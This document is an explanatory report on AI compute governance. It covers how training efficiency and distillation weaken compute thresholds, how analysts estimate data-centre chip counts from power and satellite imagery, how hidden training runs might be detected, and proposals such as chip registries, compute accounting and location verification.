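V4-Flash, one of DeepSeek's two V4 models, took about three-quarters of the training compute of the original V3, by the parameter formula. In DeepSeek's own tests, its base version beats that of V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks. DeepSeek credits the improvement partly to a more efficient design.

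### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation can also save a developer computation. DeepSeek used it on V3, which learned from R1 how to check and reconsider its own reasoning.

For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined their abilities in one model. The combined model writes its own answers and is trained using the probabilities the specialists assign to possible words at each point, so that it learns from its mistakes.

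Distillation takes very little computation compared with pre-training. If a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 billion tokens of answers, it uses 2 × 10^21 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Training a model of V3's size on those answers takes another 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The total is about a thousandth of V3's training compute. If the teacher model belongs to another company, about half of this computation happens on that company's servers, where it looks like ordinary customer use.

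The official who spoke to Reuters said DeepSeek's new model had probably relied on distillation from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had complained of Chinese start-ups doing this, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek* reports that the US government later accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model Fable to build Kimi K3.

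The evidence for the Kimi K3 accusation is weak. A newsletter, *The Model That Rattled Wall Street*, notes that neither Anthropic nor the government has published any evidence, and that researchers have questioned whether Moonshot had enough time. According to the newsletter, Anthropic's February 2026 complaint about three Chinese developers is better documented. Moonshot has not responded to the Kimi K3 accusation.

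Training on a competitor's model is common elsewhere too. The day before Kimi K3 came out, the American company led by Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, said it had trained its first model partly on answers from an earlier Moonshot model. So a strong model with a small compute total is poor evidence of hidden chips, whichever country it comes from.

### Gains after pre-training

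DeepSeek reported that V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2% of the model's total. On 2,048 chips, that is about two and a half hours. The figure excludes the work that went into R1, but it shows that post-training may occupy a cluster only briefly, even though users notice its effects a great deal.

Some gains need no further training. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they write more steps. DeepSeek says that V4-Flash, in its most thorough mode, matches OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests. This mode uses more computation for each answer, but the training compute is still 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

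Long answers also take less computation than they used to. With a million tokens of text in memory, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations V3.2 needs for each new token, so a user could get almost four times as many tokens from the same computation. Erben and colleagues accept that developments like these have weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability.

### How fast a fixed threshold loses meaning

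Researchers disagree widely about how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. Current estimates include about threefold a year, about sixfold, and 16- to 60-fold. The table applies each rate to a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today. The last column shows how long until a developer could train an equally capable model in ninety days on 760 H100s, the most a restricted company can rent from a data centre without a licence under the US rule of November 2026. The calculation assumes 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

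| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 760 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 16 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4 months |

At the highest rate, after two years a single H100 could do the whole job within ninety days. This is hard to believe, which suggests the rate could hold only briefly, or only for developers who are catching up. Distillation may explain part of the spread in rates, since a student model looks extremely efficient if nobody counts the computation that went into its teacher model.

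Estimating the yearly gain in training efficiency from a single pair of models can produce an even stranger result. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and took less than a tenth of the compute, a pace that would amount to a gain of about 350-fold over a year. But the two companies chose very different designs, and Meta could have built a model that needed less compute at the time.

Even the threefold rate is a serious problem for a law that regulates a fixed level of capability. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train when the law is passed takes a ninth of that two years later, and its developer no longer has to report it. Lowering the threshold each year would keep such models covered, but would also cover a growing number of weak models whose developers used computation less efficiently.

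The main argument for keeping compute thresholds is that large developers can use the same efficiency improvements as small ones. A company that quadruples its compute and becomes three times as efficient can do the equivalent of twelve times as much training as the year before, while one that stays at 10^25 FLOP gets only the threefold gain. The most capable models should therefore still tend to come from the largest runs. Erben and colleagues would use thresholds to identify these models, and advise against using thresholds to track a particular level of capability.

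DeepSeek's own assessment of V4-Pro partly supports them. The model scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, and DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind. A regulator who wants to know which models are the most advanced can tolerate that gap, but one who worries about a specific dangerous ability has less reason to, because a model just under the threshold could acquire that ability a few months after the leaders.

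## Electricity use and satellite images as evidence of training

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a site holds from its power supplies and cooling equipment, because chips need electricity to run and nearly all of it turns into heat that has to leave the building. This method doesn't rely on invoices or shipping labels, which smugglers can falsify. The two Colossus data centres that xAI (now called SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, Tennessee, are a good test of the method, because the company has disclosed how many chips they contain.

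### Watts per chip

In February 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips, three-quarters of them H100s and the rest H200s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the computing equipment needed 278 MW at the time, which gives

278 million W ÷ 200,000 chips ≈ 1,390 W per chip

The rounder figure of 300 MW would give 1,500 W per chip, but Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) used it that September, when the site also had about 30,000 Blackwells. Nvidia rates the H100 itself at 700 W, so about half of the equipment's power goes to other hardware, such as ordinary processors, memory and network switches.

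Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the second site's equipment at 946 MW from June 2026. At 1,390 W per chip, that would be 681,000 chips. The real number is about 440,000, according to the stock-market listing filing of SpaceX, xAI's parent company. All of them are Blackwells, which need more power per chip, about 2,150 W including their share of the other equipment.

The figure from Colossus 1 therefore overstates the number of chips by 55%. It also understates the computing power by 39%, since 681,000 Hoppers would supply 681,000 H100-equivalents and the Blackwells supply about 1.11 million. Each newer chip uses more electricity but does more arithmetic per watt, so an analyst who assumes the wrong generation misjudges both the number of chips and their computing power.

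A better conversion comes from the Blackwells that xAI added to Colossus 1 in July 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the site rose by 62 MW for 30,000 chips, or about 2,070 W per chip. Dividing 946 MW by this gives 458,000 chips, 4% too many. But the 946 MW seems to come from the same filing as the chip count, which makes the close match weaker evidence. The filing lists about 830 MW of server power, and Epoch AI normally adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 946 MW. Satellite images provide a more independent check, and Epoch AI calculated from them that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW.

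An analyst also has to know whether a power figure covers the whole facility or only its computing equipment. The whole facility uses more power, mainly because of cooling. Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times equipment power at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. The table shows how the estimate for Colossus 2 would change if the 946 MW covered the whole facility or if the chips were Hoppers. The last column gives the upper limit on training compute over ninety days, assuming 60% utilisation and 8-bit numbers.

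| What the 946 MW covers | Chip type | Chips | H100-equivalents | Upper limit in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | Hopper | 681,000 | 681,000 | 6.4 × 10^27 |
| Computing equipment | Blackwell | 440,000 | 1,110,000 | 1.0 × 10^28 |
| Whole facility, ratio 1.2 | Hopper | 567,000 | 567,000 | 5.3 × 10^27 |
| Whole facility, ratio 1.2 | Blackwell | 367,000 | 927,000 | 8.7 × 10^27 |
| Whole facility, ratio 1.4 | Hopper | 486,000 | 486,000 | 4.5 × 10^27 |
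| Whole facility, ratio 1.4 | Blackwell | 314,000 | 794,000 | 7.4 × 10^27 |

The second row describes the real site. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, its chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in ninety days, roughly 85 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. No single developer could count on even that much, because Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use the site.

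How much computing a site gets from its power also depends on who designed its chips. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle first, at 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene third, at 824 MW. But Epoch AI lists Abilene at 1.02 million H100-equivalents and New Carlisle at 818,000, presumably because Amazon's Trainium chips do less arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI has apparently since raised its power figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which would make it the largest site.

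### Reading capacity from cooling equipment

Most companies don't publish chip counts, so Epoch AI usually has to infer them from what is visible outside the building. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through news reports, permits and company announcements, then buy satellite images of them. They look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

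The researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. They then estimate each unit's capacity with a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The formula is:

equipment power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. The researchers estimate the chips from the power by looking at which chips the owner was buying about three months earlier.

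At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, 5.5 metres across. Using its model, it estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit implied. In theory, an estimate could be twice the true cooling capacity or half of it. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it had adjusted the model to fit those same figures, so errors at a new site could be larger. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site it puts at 946 MW, that means a range of 676 to 1,324 MW, with a one-in-five chance that the true value is outside the range.

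Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes its estimates harder for others to reproduce.

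Permits and grid connections help catch such errors. Backup generators burn diesel, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit that lists them. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, but some of the largest sites have far fewer, and a company may change its plans after filing. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared estimates from six sources, including the substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

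Dated images are also useful for testing a company's claims. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI's estimate for 13 January was 239 MW. The images showed that the site lacked the equipment for 1 GW, and a site can't run chips for long without cooling them.

An estimate can change suddenly even when no chips have moved. In September 2025, Epoch AI lowered its figure for Colossus 1 from 340 to 268 MW when images showed that workers had removed some of the chillers while installing cooling towers. By November the estimate was back at 340 MW.

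### Finding an undeclared site

Researchers knew about the Colossus sites before they looked for them in satellite images. To find an undeclared site, they would have to distinguish it from every other large building in a region. The largest sites should be easy to pick out. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that Abilene will cover more ground than 450 football pitches and take a few thousand construction workers about two years to build.

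*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW but might miss smaller ones. The paper equates 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s, but the figure from Colossus 1 suggests about 7,200 once the rest of the equipment is included. The table shows how much equipment power a developer would need to finish various training runs in ninety days, at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

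| Training run | H100s | Power with H100s | Power with Blackwells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 2.7 MW |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 13,000 | 18 MW | 11 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP, the Californian and New York threshold | 32,000 | 45 MW | 27 MW |

Satellites should therefore be able to find a site that could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in ninety days. They might well miss one that could only reach the European threshold, and sites that could train a model like Llama 3.1 405B are close to the limit of what satellites can detect. Will DePue estimates 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which would draw about 5 MW. Detection also gets harder over time, because each new generation of chips can do more training with the same power. In January 2019, the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity needed only 13 MW, according to Epoch AI.

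Epoch AI's database of data centres generally includes American sites only if they will need at least about 100 MW when complete, and it focuses on those that opened in 2024 or later. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, up from about 15% a year earlier. Much of the missing capacity is probably in ordinary data centres whose owners have no reason to hide them, which would make a hidden one harder to notice.

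An analyst who finds a data centre may still not know what it is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others and may not always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Thermal images could help show which buildings are operating, because a data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. Heat is a much weaker clue for underwater data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that satellite sensors precise enough to measure sea temperature have coarse resolution, though ordinary and radar images could still show such a site being built and installed.

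Grid records are incomplete when a company generates its own electricity. Cleanview, citing a utility document from May 2025, reports that Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW from the grid, with another 150 MW requested. Epoch AI estimated that the equipment alone required 278 MW. An analyst using only the 150 MW grid figure would have calculated at most 108,000 chips, about half the real number. For Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi and ran power lines to the site, so an analyst who looked only at Tennessee's grid and permits would have missed much of its power supply.

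*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, searching for hidden sites will become unworkable before other kinds of enforcement do. They add that if a government could track every new chip, it would have to search only once, for the chips that already existed.

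### Telling training from inference

A monthly electricity bill reveals little about the kind of work a site's chips did, but more frequent measurements of power use can reveal more. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together roughly once a second. Chips answering users' requests don't share a cycle like this, because requests of different lengths arrive and finish all the time.

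Three experiments tested whether software could recognise training from signals of this kind. Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for the rhythm in the power use of a whole data centre (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single chip (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026).

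| Experiment | Measurement | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a data centre, at least twice a second | Simulated five-minute records | At least 96% of training found, with 1% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one H200, 10 million times a second | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks | 97% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in chip readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips | 98.2% accuracy |

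Kimpson and colleagues studied the most practical case, metering a building's power supply, which an inspector could do without touching the chips. The rhythm of power use drifts during training because the whole run slows down whenever one chip does. Methods that looked for a fixed rhythm failed, so the researchers used one from sonar and the search for gravitational waves that can follow a changing rhythm. The detection rate fell from 94% to 32% when the meter averaged its readings over a full second instead of half a second.

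The method was developed without measurements from a real data centre, because companies keep such data private. Its model of training power is based on published measurements, but the inference part was built for the study and hasn't been compared with real records. The method detects a regular cycle in power use, and a scientific program, a large batch of inference jobs or a small training run that the rules allow can have a similar cycle. Batteries that protect the grid from sudden changes in demand may also smooth the signal, in which case the meter has to go between the batteries and the chips. Colossus 2 has such batteries beside it.

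Gargiulo and Kulp used real hardware and could recognise training by the parameter-update step, which inference lacks. But they tested one chip, and an inspector would need access to the servers to attach the sensor. Rahman and Tajdari's method needs no extra equipment and worked on chip models it had not been used on before, but it depends on readings that the operator's own software reports.

Even an honest operator would cause some false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work as training. If ten of a cloud provider's 1,000 customers were training models, a single 30-second reading from each customer would flag nearly all ten, along with about thirty who were doing something else. Observing for longer can reduce false alarms. At a site that only served users, a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window would produce about three false alarms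 a day, but Kimpson and colleagues combined a day's windows into one test and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

An operator can also disguise its work or falsify some of these signals, and accuracy fell when the researchers tried this.

Even after recognising that training took place, officials must still estimate how much. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation that a power record would allow, but Kimpson and colleagues say that such limits are weak against an operator who is trying to hide something. This is partly because a small share of a large site's electricity can power a large training run. If officials could account for 90% of the electricity at Colossus 2, the other 10% would run about 44,000 Blackwell chips. In ninety days, those chips could perform 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly nine times the computation used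 to train Llama 3.1 405B. Officials would need the operator's logs, and an auditor to check them, to rule out a run of that size.

### One training run at several sites

Every upper limit so far assumes that a training run stays at one site. If a developer connects several sites, the run can use more power than any one of them has, so an analyst has to add up the power of all of them. Google already trains models across several data centres, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Epoch AI's database isn't designed for this, because it treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them, and lists more distant ones separately.

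Splitting a run across several sites also makes them harder to find. A run of 10^26 FLOP that needs 45 MW at one site would need only 4.5 MW at each of ten sites, and satellite images might not reveal sites that small.

The main obstacle to splitting a training run between sites is the network. Suppose two sites train a model with 400 billion parameters. After each step, they have to send each other their proposed changes to the parameters, which at 16 bits each come to 800 GB. If a step takes one second, the connection has to carry 6,400 gigabits a second in each direction, the capacity of sixteen 400-gigabit links. With a method such as DiLoCo, the sites might exchange changes only every ten minutes. The average would then fall to about 11 gigabits a second, which a single commercial fibre link can carry.

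The chips at each site would still work in step between exchanges with other sites, so a fast electricity meter there should still show the rhythm of training. Officials would also need network records to establish that the sites were training the same model. The US rule on remote access adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so it depends on somebody having those records.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

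Malaysia's planned disclosure law would let officials compare data centres' AI chip imports with their electricity use. Announcing the plan on 12 November 2026, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). He wants restricted chips to stay in the country for domestic use, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

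The comparison could expose a large fraud. The 2,107 servers that Super Micro's auditors counted in Southeast Asia would have needed about 23 MW if they were working H100 servers, while non-working replicas use no electricity. The comparison could also be used to check a company like Megaspeed, whose affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. That hardware would need roughly 180 to 190 MW of equipment power across the company's sites, whether the chips were H100s or B200s.

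Smaller losses would be much harder to see. If an operator declares 10,000 B200s, the chips and their other equipment would need about 21.5 MW. Data centres typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity, so with cooling the meter should read between 15 and 24 MW. If the site would normally use 24 MW, about 3,600 chips could be removed before the reading fell below 15 MW. Those chips could perform 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days, nearly three times the European threshold.

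Weather alone can considerably change how much electricity data centres use. The Straits Times' *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026) reports that data centres used 9.3% of Malaysia's electricity in one week of August 2026, up from an average of 7% that year, and that an official attributed the rise to the extra cooling needed in hot weather. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that chips rarely use exactly their rated power and that operators may take a long time to install them. An honest operator who has not yet installed new servers and a smuggler who has removed them could therefore report the same imports and the same low power use for months.

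Serial numbers and inspections would help tell the two apart, but Johari didn't say whether the law would require either. His plan to charge operators for all the power they reserve may help in the meantime, because a company that booked 100 MW to make its chip imports look plausible would have to pay for it.

On 24 November, The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported that operators would have to declare only chips covered by US export controls. This makes it less useful to compare declared chips with electricity use, because the meter also records power used by undeclared chips. An operator whose restricted chips had been moved elsewhere could say that its other chips were using the power. The government expects to put the bill before Parliament in 2027, after the US deadline of February 2027 for data centres with large Chinese customers.

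The comparison would not reveal remote use by Chinese companies. Johari's ministry said it did not yet have details of data centres' customers in China. Many operators may not have those details either, because they provide only the building, power and cooling, and their tenants decide who uses the chips.

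## A registry of chips with inspections

A regulator who finds a data centre and meters its electricity still depends on the operator to say which chips are inside and what they computed. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for checking both. Governments could use it to enforce rules about large training runs, either against companies at home or against each other under a treaty. A registry would list the owner of every advanced AI chip, and each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. Developers would have to keep training records that account for what the chips saved, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips.

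### Following chips from the factory

The registry would start at the factory, because few factories can make these chips efficiently (fewer than two dozen worldwide in 2023). An international body would count each factory's output, for instance by monitoring key machines by video, and track the silicon through cutting and packaging. If any went missing, whoever held it last would be responsible for it. When a finished chip reached its buyer, the registry would link its serial number to that owner, who would have to report any later resale or breakage.

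The registry would identify individual chips, which revenue tables and export licences do not. Inspectors visiting a company like Megaspeed could compare the chips they found with a reliable total, and they would notice if the same serial number turned up in both Johor and Shanghai. But even a complete registry would not record how the chips were used.

### What each chip would save

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds a portion of the parameters and updates it at every step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip at random moments and copy that portion to storage the owner controls. It would also calculate a hash of the portion, a short code that would almost certainly differ if even one parameter changed. The firmware would save the hash in memory that only it can write to, or send it to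 a server that the inspectors trust. The pauses have to be random because an owner who knew when the next one was due could load a harmless model just before it.

The chip would also have to reject any firmware its manufacturer had not approved, or the owner could install a version that saved nothing. Nvidia has used a similar lock to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips.

A snapshot proves that a chip held certain numbers at some point. By itself it is almost useless, because inspectors can't tell from one portion of a model how large the whole model was, how long the developer had been training it or on what data.

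### Records that explain the snapshots

To interpret a snapshot, inspectors need a record that Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the settings of the run, the data in the order the model saw them, and complete copies of the model saved during training, known as checkpoints. Repeating the run from a genuine transcript should produce parameters very close to those in the snapshot. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would choose a few stretches between neighbouring checkpoints and repeat only those.

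This is the least developed part of the design. It builds on proof of learning, a method published in 2021 that lets developers prove a model is theirs, but other researchers have since found ways to fake the evidence. Shavit needs a stronger method, because a developer hiding a forbidden run has the true transcript to start from and might spend more on the fake than on the run itself. He leaves this problem open but suggests partial defences. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, and developers could commit to their data and settings before training begins. That commitment is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model may produce the training data during the run.

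Another defence uses the starting values that Will DePue searched for in Chinese models. A developer might disguise a run of 10^26 FLOP as ten runs of 10^25, each beginning where the last one ended. To expose this, Shavit would require every run to begin with values from a known generator and a short seed. Inspectors could recreate those values, and a partly trained model would not match them.

A genuine transcript proves how a developer trained one model, but the developer could submit accurate records of its permitted runs and leave out a forbidden one. The snapshots are meant to prevent this, because a chip used in the missing run would hold a hash that matches none of the submitted records.

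### What inspectors would check

In principle, chips could send their hashes to inspectors over a network. Shavit doesn't rely on this, because an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, so he wants people to examine the hardware.

An inspector would confirm a chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. A dummy server of the kind alleged in the Super Micro case would have no hashes to read. An owner who didn't want inspectors in the building could remove a server's storage and send the rest to a neutral site. The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends on how many took part in the training run.

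### A simplified sampling calculation

Suppose a forbidden run used 1% of all registered chips, and that examining any one of those chips would be enough to prove it. This is simpler than Shavit's own calculation. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of having had nothing to do with the run, so the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one that took part is

1 − 0.99^n

If a training run used 1% of the registered chips, a random sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one that was used. If the run used 0.1%, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. The size of the registry makes almost no difference, since a 1% share requires a sample of about 300 whether there are one million chips or thirty million.

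Inspectors sampling registered chips would miss a run that used only unregistered ones, however large the sample. Smuggled chips could be enough for a very large run. The low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is 300,000 H100-equivalents. If someone gathered them for one run, they could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, nine times the Californian threshold.

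### Shavit's own calculation

Shavit allows for sampled chips that took part in a run but saved no snapshot of it. He assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips in a thirty-day run would save at least one. His main example is a run of about 10^25 FLOP somewhere in a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. He wants a 90% chance of detecting the run within thirty days of its end.

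The run would need about 1,300 of these chips, or 0.013% of the total, working at full speed for thirty days. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The number of samples depends on the run's share of the world's computing power, not on how many chips supply that power. Shavit's ten million fast chips equal 30 million H100s, close to the 31 million estimated earlier for mid-2026, so his total of 232 inspectors is about right for today's stock if his other assumptions hold. For the Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same formula gives about 23,000 chips to inspect each year, which would take 23 inspectors. But if the world's computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, finding a run of fixed size will take 3.3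 times as many inspectors each year as the year before.

The task is much smaller for a single company. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need about 770 samples a year to watch for a run of 10^25 FLOP at a company with 100,000 H100s. But several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so he proposes that an international body draw its sample as if all the chips had one owner.

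He assumes that chips run at full speed, which makes the estimate cautious. At 40% utilisation, a forbidden run would need two and a half times as many chips, so inspectors would need proportionally fewer samples. But the 90% applies only to runs that reach at least twice the threshold. A snapshot from the first 10^25 FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. To be equally sure of catching runs that only just reach the threshold, inspectors would have to look for runs half that size, which doubles the number of samples.

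Using fewer chips for longer would hardly help a developer avoid detection. A run on a twelfth as many chips lasts twelve times as long, so inspectors get twelve times as many chances to find one of the chips. Shavit finds that lengthening a run this way lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the run lasts a hundred times longer. Using more chips for a shorter time would not help either, because the run still produces the same number of snapshots, spread over more chips.

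### Chips that would not save snapshots

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for firmware to tell that work from AI training. Until someone finds one, he accepts that some chips will have to run without snapshots. He would also like to exempt some chips used for teaching and small experiments. Inspectors could therefore rule out a forbidden run only on the chips they were allowed to monitor.

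This exemption could make the scheme much less effective. If it covered 1% of the world's chips in mid-2026, that would be about 310,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips. Unlike with smuggled chips, inspectors would know who owned the exempt ones, but they would need another way to find out whether anyone was using them together.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

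Two later studies rely less on logs inside the chip. Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, as does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. A data centre's operator declares what its chips did, inspectors check a selection of those jobs, and the parties then calculate whether the chip-hours left unaccounted for would be enough for a forbidden run.

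For example, 10,000 H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours in ninety days. Suppose the operator declares 12 million for permitted training, 7 million for inference and 1.6 million for repairs and idle time. The remaining million could perform about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. The upper limit, at 60% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, is 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold of 10^25. If the declaration is true, the operator couldn't have completed an undeclared run of that threshold size there in that time.

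But the operator may have exaggerated how long its permitted work took. If the inference needed only 4 million chip-hours, another 3 million were available for other work, and the upper limit rises to 1.7 × 10^25. Inspectors could check by re-running 1% of the inference on similar chips, which would take 40,000 chip-hours instead of the declared 70,000.

An operator could defeat this test by submitting deliberately slow code, which would be just as slow when the inspectors ran it. Inspectors therefore have to judge how long efficient code would have taken. This is harder because even honest developers have reported utilisation ranging from 7.7% to 56%. Baker and colleagues list this judgement among the problems that still need research, along with detecting programs written to deceive a partial re-run.

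Baker and colleagues suggest attaching power meters or other sensors to the chips to get an independent measure of their total work, which could be compared with the declared work. They also suggest network taps, which would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declaration. Inspectors could add both to chips already in use, whereas Shavit's snapshots need suitable security features in the chip or in a processor permanently attached to it.

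Baker and colleagues don't expect any single method to be completely reliable. They describe six layers of verification, each ideally able to expose a violation by itself. One is built into the chips, and two use the external devices. The other three, which governments could start with relatively little preparation, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

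### Limiting the connections between chips

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical on chips meant for other uses. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Text can pass through a slow link easily, but the updates that chips exchange during training are far too large.

With a limit of 10 megabits a second, for instance, a group could still exchange about 300,000 tokens a second with its users, at four bytes per token, but it would need more than a week to send one full set of changes for a model with 400 billion parameters. A group of 128 H100s training on its own could perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in ninety days at 40% utilisation, so it would need over six years to reach the European threshold.

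Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. Inspectors would need to visit the site and keep watching it, because an operator could otherwise add cables after they left. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the chips themselves could enforce a limit on how many may be connected.

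Small groups could still do useful post-training, however. The stage that improved Tülu 405B would take 128 H100s less than three hours.

### Locating chips by signal delay

Inspectors can't visit every chip, but an online chip can provide some evidence of where it is. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a signature made from a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with H100s.

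The method works because signals can't travel faster than light. In optical fibre they cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip between server and chip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 km from the server. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Johor, so a chip that answered a server near Johor in that time could not be in mainland China. A round trip of 40 milliseconds would be inconclusive, because a busy network can also cause a delay. Near a border, even a quick reply may not show which country a chip is in.

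*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank IAPS, finds that signal checks are much less precise than satellite navigation but harder to fake. It estimates that a software system for them would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, concluded in September 2026 that signal checks were the cheapest option under the proposed US law.

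The greatest danger is that somebody extracts a chip's secret key. A computer in Malaysia could then sign replies for a chip in China. Chips that are switched off or disconnected do not reply, which is normal for new stock in a warehouse. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests using signal checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Video tours would be cheaper than visits, but an operator could stage them or fake the footage with AI.

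A registry helps inspectors identify chips that don't reply. If 10,000 registered chips should have been running in Johor for six months and 3,000 have never replied, inspectors know which serial numbers to ask about. Without the registry, they might not know those chips existed.

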